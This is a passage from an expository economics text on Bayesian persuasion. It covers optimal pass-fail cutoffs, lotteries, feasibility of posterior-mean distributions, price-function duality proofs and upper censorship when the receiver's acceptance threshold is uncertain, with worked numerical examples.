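Kolotilin and colleagues illustrate this in the 2019 paper with scores that imply expected qualities of 0, 1/4 and 1, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and a threshold of 1/2. Out of 60 candidates, 10 are at 1, 40 are at 1/4 and 10 are at 0. The 10 candidates at 1 each exceed the threshold by 1/2, for a total surplus of 5 points. Each candidate at 1/4 falls short by 1/4, so the surplus is enough to pass 20 of the 40.

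| Rule | Who passes, out of 60 | Average of those who pass | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff with a lottery at 1/4 | 10 at 1 and a random 20 at 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cutoff without a lottery | 10 at 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Top and bottom together | 10 at 1 and 10 at 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Without a lottery, the sender cannot include any of the middle group, because passing all 50 candidates at 1/4 or above would lower the average to 0.4 and the receiver would reject them all. The sender's best plain cutoff passes only the top 10, as under full disclosure.

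The last row of the table is unusual because the sender passes the worst candidates and fails better ones. Each of the worst candidates uses 1/2 a point of slack, compared with 1/4 for each of the better ones, but there are only 10 of them, so the slack covers the whole group. The exchange argument fails here because the sender must pass all of a group or none of it, and so can't swap a few candidates at a time. A small group can therefore fit within the slack when a large one doesn't, even if it uses more slack per candidate.

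*On Monotone Persuasion*, by Kolotilin and colleagues, gives an even stranger case. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates are at 1, 30 are at 0 and 20 are slightly above 0, and that the threshold is 0.625. The best rule without a lottery passes the candidates at 1 and at 0 and fails the 20 in between. The receiver then accepts 80 percent, almost exactly what the sender could achieve by lottery, because the small difference between the two weak groups lets the sender pass one and fail the other without randomizing.

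Few senders could use such a rule openly. Kolotilin and colleagues observe that a bank regulator may be unable to run a stress test that credibly randomises or that gives weaker banks higher scores. A school that gave weaker students higher grades would look unfair, and students would exploit it, since a candidate at 1/4 could pass by doing worse. Lotteries are hard to check, because an outsider who sees one candidate at 1/4 pass and another fail cannot easily tell whether the sender drew lots or chose a favourite.

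One way to run the lottery is to rank all candidates by expected quality, break ties by lot, and pass a fixed share from the top. Babichenko and colleagues define their threshold rules in essentially this way, and cite earlier work showing that one of these rules is always optimal when the receiver has two options. In the example with three scores, the sender would pass the top half. If the sender publishes the pass rate in advance, outsiders can check it, although they would still have to trust the draw.

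The problem is smaller when scores are finer. A sender who drops the lottery and fails everyone at the cutoff score loses at most the acceptances of the candidates with that score. In the three-score example, two-thirds of candidates are at the cutoff score, and he loses the acceptances of a third of all candidates. In the running example, a test that reports whole numbers gives any one score to under 3 percent of candidates, so with a plain cutoff he loses fewer than 3 acceptances per 100 candidates.

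## Checking that no other signal does better

The exchange argument shows that a cutoff beats any other way of choosing who passes. But it first merges all reports into "pass" and "fail", which does the sender no harm only because the receiver has two options and the sender knows her threshold. A more general method describes every distribution of posterior means that a signal can produce and then finds the best one. When the threshold is known, this method confirms in two separate ways that the cutoff is optimal. It also works when merging the reports would make the sender worse off.

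### Which distributions a signal can produce

A signal can group candidates, but it cannot make their scores more informative. If a report leads the receiver to expect a quality of 65, the candidates who get that report have expected qualities that average 65, even if some are at 60 and others at 72. Replacing each value in H with the expected qualities of the candidates behind it gives F. Because those expected qualities average to the value they replace, F is a mean-preserving spread of H.

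Conversely, if F is a mean-preserving spread of H, the sender can produce H. The spread determines the mix of candidates that must be assigned to each value in H, and the rule that turned the prosecutor's target beliefs into an investigation then gives the probability of each report.

In the earlier example with three scores, half of the candidates passed, and their average score was 1/2. Of those who passed, one-third must have scored 1 and two-thirds must have scored 1/4. Since two-thirds of all candidates scored 1/4, each of them should pass with probability (1/2 × 2/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, which is the lottery found earlier.

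Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, states the result this way: a signal can produce H if and only if F is a mean-preserving spread of H. Economists call such an H feasible. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, trace the mathematics to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's 1934 work on inequalities. Blackwell and others generalised it, and Strassen gave the most general version in 1965.

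### The condition as a graph

To check the condition for a particular H, it helps to draw a curve. For any quality level x, let I_H(x) be the average amount by which posterior means fall short of x, counting zero for those at x or above:

I_H(x) = average of max(0, x − m) under H

This is also the area under the cumulative distribution of H up to x. The slope of the curve at x is the share of candidates whose posterior mean is below x, so it rises from 0 to 1 and the curve is convex. Rothschild and Stiglitz represented distributions by such curves in 1970. Gentzkow and Kamenica combined the idea with Blackwell's theorem in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) to describe which posterior means a signal can induce.

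H is feasible if and only if it has the same mean as F and its curve never rises above the curve for F. Full disclosure therefore gives the highest feasible curve. No disclosure gives the lowest, max(0, x − μ), because everyone's posterior mean is then μ. Every feasible curve lies between these two, and every convex curve between them comes from some signal.

The example with five equally likely results (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60) is small enough to work out in full. The pass-fail rule gives 60 percent of candidates a posterior mean of 50 and the other 40 percent a posterior mean of 25.

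| x | No disclosure | Pass-fail | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

No signal can give two-thirds of candidates a posterior mean of 50 and one-third a posterior mean of 20. This distribution has the required mean of 40, but its average shortfall from 30 is 10/3, compared with 2 under full disclosure. The lowest result is 20, so only candidates with that result can have a posterior mean of 20, and they are a fifth of the total.

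Merging candidates never raises the curve. A candidate 10 points below x has a shortfall of 10, and a candidate 10 points above x has none, but if the sender gives them the same report, both end up at their average, x, and the shortfall disappears. It is harder to prove that every curve below the upper one belongs to a signal. In their 2026 survey, Kleiner and colleagues start with spreads that move all the weight in an interval to its two ends, replacing each point with a lottery between the ends that has the same average. They then show that every other spread is a mixture of these.

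A law requiring the sender to disclose a minimum amount would raise the lower curve. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) studies problems with constraints on both sides and applies its results to persuasion with informativeness constraints.

### The smallest possible slope

In the running example, the prior mean is 60 and the threshold is 65. The lower curve is flat at zero up to 60 and then rises one for one, reaching 5 at 65. The upper curve is smooth, with a height of about 1.0 at 55, 2.8 at 60 and 6.0 at 65.

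The pass-fail rule leaves 44 percent of candidates at 53.7 and 56 percent at 65. Its curve is zero up to 53.7, rises in a straight line with slope 0.44 to the point (65, 5), and then follows the lower curve. The straight line is tangent to the upper curve at the cutoff, 58.97, because both have slope F(c) there. F(c) is the share of candidates below the cutoff, which is the share the rule fails.

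The slope of the curve just left of r is the share of candidates the receiver rejects, so the acceptance rate is one minus that slope. The gap between this curve and the lower curve at r is the receiver's average gain from the signal. This gap is 1.0 under full disclosure, matching the value calculated earlier, and zero under the pass-fail rule.

The sender therefore wants the feasible curve with the smallest slope just left of r. Take any signal at all, with any number of reports and any use of chance, and call this slope s. Draw a straight line with slope s backwards from the curve's height at r. Because the curve is convex, the line never rises above it. At any x below r, the line has a height of I_H(r) − s(r − x). This cannot exceed I_F(x), the height of the upper curve, while I_H(r) is at least r − μ, the height of the lower curve. Hence

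(r − μ) − s(r − x) ≤ I_F(x)

and so

s ≥ [(r − μ) − I_F(x)] / (r − x)

So every x below r gives a lower bound on the share of candidates the receiver rejects under any signal. On the graph, this bound is the slope of the line from the upper curve at x to the point (r, r − μ). The line is steepest when it is tangent to the upper curve, which happens at x = c, where its slope is F(c).

The algebra gives the same answer. Let b be the average of the candidates below c. Since candidates who pass average r and all candidates average μ, r − μ equals F(c) × (r − b). The height of the upper curve at c is F(c) × (c − b). Subtracting this height from r − μ leaves F(c) × (r − c), and dividing by r − c gives F(c). The receiver rejects at least a share F(c) of candidates under any signal, and exactly that share under the pass-fail rule.

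| x | Height of upper curve | Smallest share the receiver can reject | Largest share she can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.251 | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 55 | 0.998 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 58.97 | 2.336 | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| 60 | 2.821 | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| 62 | 3.933 | 35.6% | 64.4% |

Each row gives a valid upper limit, so a sender can learn how close he is to the best possible result without finding the exact optimal cutoff. If he tries a cutoff of 60, which passes half of the candidates, he can see from the row for 60 that he cannot win more than 56.4 percent with any signal.

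If F is uniform between 0 and 1, the upper curve is x²/2, and the line from (r, r − 1/2) is tangent to it at 2r − 1, the cutoff found earlier. *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2023) gives a quicker check for this case by showing which pairs of posterior means a sender can produce when scores are evenly spread. The two means must lie on either side of the midpoint and be no more than half the range apart. If the threshold is 0.7 and those who pass average exactly 0.7, those who fail must average at least 0.2, so at most 60 percent can pass, as found earlier.

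With only a few possible scores, the upper curve has corners. In the three-score example, its slope jumps from 1/6 to 5/6 at the score of 1/4, and the line from (1/2, 1/6) touches it at that corner with a slope of 1/2. Since 1/2 lies between 1/6 and 5/6, the sender has to use a lottery to fail some of the candidates who score 1/4 and pass others.

### A second proof, using prices

The other proof works by putting a price on each candidate. Define the price of a candidate with expected quality m as

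p(m) = max(0, (m − c)/(r − c))

In the running example, the price is zero for candidates with expected quality at or below 58.97 and rises by about 0.166 for each further point. It is 0.5 at 62, 1 at 65 and 1.83 at 70.

Any group the receiver accepts has an average expected quality of at least 65. Because the price function is convex, the average price in the group is at least the price at the group's average quality, which is at least 1. The prices in a group of n accepted candidates therefore sum to at least n. Out of 100 candidates, the 24 above the threshold have prices that sum to about 41, the next 32 have prices that sum to about 15, and the rest have a price of zero. The total is 56, so the receiver cannot accept more than 56 candidates, however the sender groups them.

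In symbols, let v(m) be the sender's payoff, which is 1 if m is at least r and 0 otherwise. For any feasible H,

average of v under H ≤ average of p under H ≤ average of p under F = 1 − F(c)

The payoff never exceeds the price, so its average under H is at most the average price under H. Because p is convex, the average price cannot fall when H spreads out into F. The final equality follows from the cutoff equation. A share 1 − F(c) of candidates score c or above, and their scores average r, so their average price is (r − c)/(r − c) = 1.

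This kind of proof comes from linear programming, where every maximisation problem has a matching minimisation problem, called its dual. Any feasible solution to the dual gives an upper bound on the value of the original problem, so a feasible choice in the original problem that reaches this bound is optimal. Kolotilin used this method to find conditions under which a proposed signal is best. Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, interpreted it as a market in which the sender buys posterior beliefs with the prior distribution.

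*The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) offers a different story, in which a wholesaler wants to buy a producer's resources for as little as possible. The producer can turn the resources into income, so the wholesaler must set prices high enough that the producer never earns more by using them than by selling them. Here the resources are the candidates and the income is acceptances. A price function with a different cutoff would also satisfy the producer but would cost the wholesaler more. If the prices started at 55 instead of 58.97, the 100 candidates would cost 60, the limit in the row for 55 in the table above. Each row of that table corresponds to one such price function, so the two proofs give the same limits.

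Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that the sender's result is optimal if some convex function never falls below the payoff and has an average under F equal to that result. This holds for any bounded payoff with a well-defined average, including one that jumps from 0 to 1, but their proof that such a function exists requires a payoff without jumps. Arieli and colleagues restate a weaker condition that allows a jump inside the range of qualities, though not at its edge, if the payoff takes its higher value at the jump. The payoff here meets that condition because an indifferent receiver accepts.

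Kleiner and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey that a designer has to find the prices by guessing a solution and then verifying it, since in general no single convex function is the smallest one above the payoff. In the running example, prices that start at 50 are lower than prices that start at 60 for a candidate at 75 (1.67 against 3), but higher for a candidate at 55 (0.33 against 0). Which set has the lower average price depends on how many candidates there are at each level, so the sender needs to know F before he can choose. For a receiver with a known threshold, the guess is easy because the cutoff equation gives it.

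### Why failing scores can stay secret or not

The price argument also shows which signals do as well as pass-fail. A signal reaches the ceiling only if the averages in the chain above are all equal, which imposes two requirements.

Each posterior mean must have a price equal to its payoff. This holds for means at or below c, where both are zero, and for a mean of exactly r, where both are 1. Means between c and r have a positive price but a payoff of zero, because they don't lead to acceptance. Means above r have a price above 1 but a payoff of only 1.

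Grouping candidates must also not lower their average price. The price function is linear on each side of c and bends only at c, so no report may mix candidates above c with candidates below it.

Together these requirements mean that, when F is continuous, every best signal passes everyone above c, with an average of exactly r, and fails everyone below c. The sender can report anything about those who fail. For example, he can give them all the same "fail", reveal their exact scores (upper censorship) or sort them into bands.

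In the running example, the sender could split the failures at an expected quality of 55. The 24 percent of candidates below 55 would then average 50.8, and the 20 percent between 55 and 58.97 would average 57.1. The receiver would reject both groups, just as she would reject a single "fail" group, and the other 56 percent would still pass. The single "fail", the split and upper censorship produce different distributions H, so the best H is not unique. On the graph, their curves differ only to the left of c. Under upper censorship, the curve follows the upper curve up to c, then continues along the same straight line as the other two.

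Kolotilin describes the best signal for a known threshold in its upper-censorship form, which reveals failing scores and pools passing ones. This sender does equally well with pass-fail, so it can use whichever is more convenient. A school might tell failing students their marks so that they know how much to improve, and it would lose no placements by letting employers see those marks too.

He has much less freedom with the passes. He could split them into two groups with different labels only if each group averaged exactly 65, and then the labels would not help the receiver decide. If one group averaged 66, the other would average less than 65 and she would reject it.

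### Why averages alone overstate the result

Kamenica and Gentzkow's original method finds the best signal using the concave closure of the sender's payoff, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the payoff. In the prosecutor's case, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. Its concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between beliefs 0 and 0.5, then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, the highest conviction rate any signal can achieve.

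With the posterior mean on the horizontal axis, the same picture gives only an upper limit, such as the 71 percent in the uniform case. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, the unknown state is −1, 0 or 1, the receiver chooses an action equal to its expected value, and the sender's payoff is the square of that action. The payoff is 1 at both ends, so its concave closure is 1 everywhere. But the sender can get a payoff of 1 every time only if the receiver always ends up certain that the state is −1 or certain that it is 1. When the state is 0, no honest report can make her certain of either.

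If the three states are equally likely, the sender can get at most 2/3, which full disclosure achieves. The graph of curves shows that no signal can produce a distribution with half its weight at −1 and half at 1, because that distribution's average shortfall from 0 is 1/2, whereas the shortfall under full disclosure is 1/3.

In the example with five test results, the concave closure over the range from 20 to 60 gives an acceptance rate of two-thirds, but the true maximum is 60 percent. The two-thirds figure relies on the distribution already ruled out, with a third of candidates at 20. The error is much larger in the running example, where expected quality follows a normal distribution and so has no lowest value. Ignoring feasibility, the sender could leave 0.5 percent of candidates at an expected quality of about −935 and the rest at 65. The mean would still be 60, and the receiver would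 accept 99.5 percent. By choosing a still lower value, the sender could get as close to 100 percent as he liked, so the concave closure gives no useful limit on the acceptance rate here.

Kolotilin notes that the obstacle in the uniform case arises with any continuous scores, because the probability that a candidate has exactly the lowest possible quality is zero. The limit can be reached exactly when F has only two values, as in the earlier test that labels equal numbers of candidates "high" (expected quality 70) and "low" (50). With a threshold of 65, the concave closure gives (60 − 50)/(65 − 50), or two-thirds, the same share that passed in that example.

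Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the concave closure over means still shows whether there is any gain. They do this by mixing the infeasible distribution with beliefs that leave the expected state at the prior mean, until a signal can produce the mixture. In the case with three states, full disclosure is such a mixture. The receiver expects the state to be −1 or 1 two-thirds of the time, in equal proportions, and 0, the prior mean, the other third. The sender gains two-thirds of what the concave closure gives, which is more than the zero he gets from no disclosure.

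The original method remains exact if the horizontal axis represents the receiver's full belief instead of only its mean. But with many possible scores, that belief is a long list of probabilities, so the graph has too many dimensions to draw. The curves and prices need only one dimension.

### Rules that can be uniquely best

The sender's average payoff is linear in H, so mixing two distributions mixes their payoffs in the same proportions. If H is a mixture of two other feasible distributions, at least one of them does at least as well as H. The sender can therefore limit his search to extreme points, which are the feasible distributions that are not mixtures of others.

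Suppose that a signal groups a range of candidates into three posterior means, 50, 60 and 70, and that its curve stays strictly below the upper curve throughout this range. The sender could move a little weight from 60 to 50 and 70 in equal amounts, or do the reverse. The gap between the curves makes both changes feasible if they are small enough. The original distribution is the average of the two results, so it is not an extreme point, and one of the changes does at least as well for the sender.

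Arieli and colleagues use this argument to show that, when F is continuous, every extreme point divides the candidates into intervals of expected quality. In each interval, the sender either reveals the exact value or uses at most two posterior means. They call the version with two means bi-pooling. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021) independently found the same result in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, as part of a more general theory that also covers auctions and the delegation of decisions.

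Pass-fail and upper censorship are both extreme points. Pass-fail pools the candidates below c into one report and those above c into another, while upper censorship reveals every score below c and pools the rest. Neither is uniquely best when the threshold is known, but each can be uniquely best for a different payoff. Arieli and colleagues prove that every extreme point is the only best distribution for some sender, and their proof gives a way to construct that sender's payoff. For pass-fail in the running example, the payoff is the price function lowered slightly everywhere except at 53.7 and 65. A sender with that payoff can reach the ceiling only if every candidate ends up at one of those two values. The best extreme point therefore depends on the sender's payoff and on F, and none can be ruled out in advance.

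With two options and a known threshold, the sender never needs two posterior means in the same interval, but he may if the receiver has three options. Suppose expected quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and an employer gives a candidate a junior post if expected quality is at least 1/3 and a senior post if it is at least 2/3. The school values a junior post at 1 and a senior post at 2. The price function 3m is never below the school's payoff, and its average is 1.5, so no signal can give the school more than 1.5 per candidate. The school gets 1.5 if its signal leaves half of the candidates with an expected quality of 1/3 and half with 2/3, because the employer then hires all of them and gives half senior posts.

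No cutoff can produce averages of 1/3 and 2/3. If the school divides the candidates at a, the lower group averages a/2 and the upper group (1 + a)/2, which differ by 1/2 for every a, not by 1/3. The most the school can get by dividing the scale into any number of grades is 4/3, and it gets 1 from full disclosure.

Arieli and colleagues use the same pair of averages as an example and give several signals that produce it. One gives the lower report to everyone between 1/12 and 7/12 and the higher report to everyone else, including the weakest candidates. Another always gives the higher report to candidates above 2/3 and gives it to those below with probability 1/4. Under this signal, a better candidate never has a worse chance of the higher report. Arieli and colleagues prove that if the sender can randomise, some optimal signal always has this property.

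## When the acceptance threshold is uncertain

A school rarely knows exactly what quality an employer requires, and if its graduates apply to many employers, it faces many thresholds. Suppose the threshold r is random, and let G(m) be the probability that r is at most m. The receiver knows r and accepts a candidate with posterior mean m whenever r is at most m. The sender knows only G, so its expected payoff from m is G(m). If there are many receivers, G(m) is the share of them who would accept.

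The payoff now rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas with a known threshold it jumps at r. The set of distributions H that a signal can produce stays the same because it depends only on F. The threshold must also be independent of quality, so that a demanding receiver knows no more about the candidate than a lenient one.

### Why the shape of the payoff matters

Suppose expected quality in the population is uniform between 0 and 1, and the acceptance threshold r has distribution function G(r) = 3r² − 2r³. The density of thresholds is then 6r(1 − r), which peaks at 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends.

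Suppose there are equal numbers of candidates at 0.1 and 0.3. If the sender reveals them, receivers accept 2.8 percent of the first group and 21.6 percent of the second, an average of 12.2 percent. If he pools them at 0.2, receivers accept 10.4 percent. Revealing does better because more thresholds lie between 0.2 and 0.3 than between 0.1 and 0.2, so raising one candidate from 0.2 to 0.3 wins over more receivers than lowering another from 0.2 to 0.1 loses. The density of thresholds is rising in this range, which makes the payoff convex.

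The comparison reverses above the peak. Separately, candidates at 0.6 and 0.8 are accepted by 64.8 and 89.6 percent of receivers, an average of 77.2 percent. Pooling them at 0.7 raises acceptance to 78.4 percent. The sender prefers to pool because the payoff is concave here.

When the density of thresholds has a single peak, the payoff G is S-shaped, meaning that it is convex up to the peak and concave after it. The sender then wants to use upper censorship, which reveals low scores and pools high ones. The cutoff need not be at the peak, because the sender can also pool weaker candidates with strong ones to raise the weaker candidates' chance of acceptance.

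### The theorem and the cutoff

In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin and colleagues prove that if G is S-shaped, upper censorship is optimal for every F with a density. For any G that is not S-shaped, they construct an F for which upper censorship is not optimal. Such a G must have a concave stretch below a convex one. If nearly all candidates are on the convex stretch and a few are on the concave one, the sender does better by pooling the low scores and revealing the high ones. At the extremes, full disclosure is optimal for every F exactly when G is convex throughout, and no disclosure is optimal for every F exactly when G is concave throughout.

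To find the cutoff, let a be the average quality of those who pass, and suppose the sender raises c slightly. The candidates at the cutoff leave the passing group, and the payoff from each falls from G(a) to G(c). The remaining passes now have a higher average, which rises at the rate (a − c) × f(c) / [1 − F(c)] given earlier. Multiplying this by G′(a), the slope of the payoff at a, and by the share who pass, 1 − F(c), gives the gain. The net effect per unit of cutoff is

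f(c) × [G(c) − G(a) + G′(a)(a − c)]

At an interior optimum this is zero, so

G(c) = G(a) + G′(a)(c − a)

The line tangent to G at a must cross G at c. Kolotilin and colleagues show that when G is S-shaped, the sender's payoff has a single peak as c varies, so the sender can find the best cutoff by trial. If the bracket is negative at the lowest score, the sender should reveal nothing. They also show that c lies below the point where G turns from convex to concave and a lies above it, so the passing group's average score is higher than the most common threshold.

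To prove that no other signal does better, they use a price function p. Let p(m) equal G(m) below c and follow the tangent line from c upwards. For an S-shaped G with c chosen as above, p is convex and never falls below G, so by the earlier argument no signal can earn more than the average of p under F. Upper censorship earns exactly this average, because p equals the payoff below c and is linear above it, so its average over the passing group is its value at a, which is G(a).

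If G is strictly S-shaped, upper censorship is the only optimal signal. Unlike a sender who knows the threshold, a sender who doesn't cannot report whatever he likes about the failures, because some receivers accept them.

### The example solved

With uniform F, the passing group averages a = (1 + c)/2. The tangent line at a exceeds the cubic G by 2(m − a)²(m − 3/2 + 2a), so the line crosses G at 3/2 − 2a. Setting this crossing point equal to c gives c = 1/4 and a = 5/8. The line then exceeds G by 2(m − 5/8)²(m − 1/4), which is never negative for m above 1/4, so the price function never falls below the payoff.

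Upper censorship with cutoff c wins a share

1/2 + c(1 − c)³/4

of acceptances, and a pass-fail rule with the same cutoff wins

1/2 + c(1 − c)(1 − 2c)/4

| Cutoff | Pass-fail | Upper censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no disclosure) | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 0.100 | 0.5180 | 0.5182 |
| 0.211 | 0.5241 | 0.5259 |
| 0.250 | 0.5234 | 0.5264 |
| 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.5156 |
| 0.750 | 0.4766 | 0.5029 |

Full disclosure also yields exactly 0.5. The best pass-fail rule, with a cutoff of 0.211, yields 0.5241, which is 91 percent of the gain available from upper censorship. Strict pass-fail is optimal when the sender knows the threshold, but only nearly optimal here.

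The shortfall comes from pooling the failing scores. With a cutoff of 1/4, those who fail score 1/8 on average, and receivers accept 4.3 percent of them. If the sender reveals their scores, receivers accept 5.5 percent, because the payoff is convex over that range. Splitting the failures into two grades at 1/8 raises the overall acceptance probability from 0.5234 to 0.5256, which is three-quarters of the gain from revealing every failing score.

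The receiver now benefits from the sender's best signal, whereas she did not when he knew her threshold. Her average gain is 0.094 with no disclosure, 0.122 under the best pass-fail rule, 0.127 under upper censorship and 0.150 with full disclosure. The sender cannot set the group's average exactly at each receiver's threshold, so some receivers accept a group whose average is higher than they require.

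### How much uncertainty pass-fail can tolerate

In the running example, the threshold was exactly 65. Suppose instead that thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 65. Solving the tangency condition numerically gives the following results.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Best cutoff for upper censorship | Average of those who pass | Accepted under upper censorship | Accepted under best pass-fail | Accepted under full disclosure |
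|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known) | 59.0 | 65.0 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 60.4 | 65.9 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 33.2% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 61.6 | 66.7 | 30.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

If the acceptance threshold has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the sender loses almost 10 acceptances per 100 candidates, because he has to raise the average score of those who pass to be fairly sure that receivers accept them. If he kept the old cutoff of 59 with a standard deviation of 2, the passing group would average 65 and half of the receivers would reject it. About 28 percent of candidates would then be accepted, compared with 33 percent under a higher cutoff.

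Pass-fail is almost as good as upper censorship when thresholds are close together, because no receiver would accept the failures even if their scores were published. When the thresholds have a standard deviation of 5, pass-fail is barely better than full disclosure. Some lenient receivers would then accept a candidate they knew had narrowly failed, but they reject the failing group because its average score is about 54. A sender who is very uncertain about receivers' thresholds should therefore publish the failing scores.

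In the 2019 version of their paper, Kolotilin and colleagues show in general that the sender pools more when he is more certain about the receiver, meaning that the density of thresholds is more concentrated around its peak. The cutoffs in the table agree with this result.

If the test has only a few possible scores, the best signal may need a lottery at the cutoff score, as it did with a known threshold. In *On Monotone Persuasion*, Kolotilin and colleagues prove that, for a strictly S-shaped payoff, upper censorship with the same cutoff score is still best if the sender may neither randomise nor give a weaker candidate a better report. The sender only has to decide whether to pool everyone at that score with the higher scorers or reveal their score.

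### What moves the cutoff

Kolotilin and colleagues show that three changes lower the cutoff, so that the sender pools more and reveals less.

If the receiver becomes more willing to accept, so that every threshold falls by the same amount or the same percentage, the sender can meet the new thresholds with a weaker passing group. In the cubic example, cutting every threshold by a fifth lowers the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.10 and the average score of those who pass from 0.625 to 0.55. If the thresholds fall by a third or more, the sender does best to reveal nothing.

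**A more risk-averse sender** has a payoff that is a concave function of the original sender's payoff. Suppose a government wants public support and values the share of supporters by its square root, so that going from no support to a quarter of the public is worth as much as going from a quarter to all of it. In the cubic example, its payoff is the square root of G, which is concave between 0 and 1. The government therefore reveals nothing and gets a payoff of 0.71, compared with 0.64 from full disclosure.

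**A sender who cares less about the receiver.** Let the sender's payoff from an acceptance be 1 + ρ(q − r), where q is quality and ρ is the weight he puts on the receiver's gain. His payoff from posterior mean m is then

V(m) = G(m) + ρ × (the integral of G from 0 to m)

The integral is the receiver's expected gain at m. It is convex, because she can always use better information, so a positive ρ adds a reason to reveal. In the cubic example, the cutoff rises from 0.25 at ρ = 0 to 0.42 at ρ = 1 and 0.56 at ρ = 2.

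Adding this term can spoil the S-shape, even when the density of thresholds has a single peak. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that V is S-shaped for every ρ if and only if that density is log-concave, the condition that appeared earlier for test errors. The exponential density, proportional to exp(−λr), is the borderline case. The curvature of V then has the same sign as ρ − λ at every m, so the sender reveals everything if ρ > λ and nothing if ρ < λ.

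Their main application is media censorship. Each outlet approves of the government if the government's quality exceeds the outlet's standard, and citizens differ in the quality they require to support the government. Permitting every outlet with a standard below c and banning the rest amounts to upper censorship, since citizens can work out the exact quality if it is below c and otherwise learn only that it is above c. The government bans more outlets when citizens are already inclined to support it, or when it cares less about their welfare.

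These results compare one S-shaped payoff with another. Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, ask when a more convex payoff leads to a more informative signal for every distribution F. Their condition on the original payoff, the "crater property", is that for any valley between two concave stretches, tangent lines drawn from the two sides meet on or below the graph. S-shaped payoffs have no such valley, so they satisfy the condition. If a payoff does not satisfy it, then for some F and some more convex payoff, the best signal is not more informative than before. They also prove that no change in F makes the best signal more informative for every payoff, so the effect of a different population or a better test depends on G.

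### Two groups of thresholds

If some receivers are lenient and others demanding, the density of thresholds can have two peaks, and G is then not S-shaped. For example, suppose half of the receivers require 1/4 and the other half 3/4, and expected quality is again uniform between 0 and 1.

| Signal | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 50% |
| Full disclosure | 50% |
| Best upper censorship (cutoff 1/2) | 62.5% |
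| Pass-fail (cutoff 1/2) | 75% |

Under pass-fail, candidates who pass average 3/4, so every receiver accepts them. Those who fail average 1/4, so the lenient half of receivers still accepts them. Upper censorship loses the lenient receivers whenever it reveals a candidate below 1/4. The function m + 1/4 never falls below the sender's payoff, and its average is 3/4 under any signal, so no signal can raise the acceptance rate above 75 percent. The function equals the payoff only at 1/4 and 3/4, so pass-fail is the only signal that reaches this limit. Curello and Sinander prove a general version for smooth payoffs. Whenever a payoff fails their crater test, there is a population for which revealing only whether a candidate clears a single cutoff is uniquely best.

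The result depends on how far apart the groups' thresholds are. If the thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3, the sender has the same problem as the school whose graduates could get junior or senior posts. The best signal then achieves 75 percent, and no division of the scale into grades does as well.

In *On Monotone Persuasion*, Kolotilin and colleagues study payoffs that are concave, then convex, then concave. They ask what a sender can achieve without randomising or ranking candidates backwards, and find that his best rule takes one of three forms:

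- He pools the bottom scores, pools the top scores and reveals those in the middle.
- He sets a single pass-fail cutoff.
- He reveals nothing.

When expected quality is spread widely enough, a sender without these restrictions does strictly better. He aims for the two averages at which a single line is tangent to the payoff curve. To produce them, he must either randomise or put some of the weakest candidates in the better group. A sender who may randomise never needs to rank candidates backwards, and *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) shows that this is also true when the test has only a few scores. The restricted sender therefore does worse because he may neither randomise nor rank candidates backwards.

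In the media example with a polarised society, the government permits one moderate outlet or none under the restricted rule, provided the distribution of the government's quality is wide enough. It bans even its most supportive outlets, because criticism from them would reveal that its quality is very low and drive away its existing supporters.

### When expected quality is not enough

These results all assume that payoffs depend on quality only through its mean. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, instead allow the sender's and receiver's payoffs to be nonlinear in quality. They keep the assumptions that the sender always prefers a more favourable response and that the receiver's payoff has a single peak in her response.

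They prove that the sender never needs to pool more than two quality levels in one report. If a report covers three levels, he can split it into reports that cover at most two each and lead to the same response. Under a further condition, pooling three or more levels makes him strictly worse off. He should then pair quality levels instead of grouping everyone above a cutoff together.

One pattern, called "disclose-pair", is the counterpart of upper censorship. In the paper's example, the sender reveals every quality below 1/3 and pairs each remaining quality below 1/2 with one above it, using three strong candidates for each weak one. One report covers qualities 1/3 and 1, for an expected quality of 5/6, and another covers 0.45 and 0.65, for an expected quality of 0.6. If the receiver's payoff were linear in quality and the sender cared only about acceptance, he could merge or split reports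 with the same average quality without lowering his payoff. If payoffs are nonlinear, the spread within each pair matters too.

Kolotilin and colleagues show that, with three or more quality levels, disclosing nothing is also suboptimal for almost every payoff function the sender could have, even if the sender and receiver want opposite things.

The best signal may give the riskiest pairs either the most or the least favourable response, depending on how the payoffs curve. Guo and Shmaya (2017), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, describe a case where these pairs get the least favourable response and the receiver has her own evidence about quality. In their example, a theorist promotes a job candidate to a department chair, who wants to hire if quality is at least 3/4. Quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the chair is privately optimistic with a probability equal to the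 candidate's quality.

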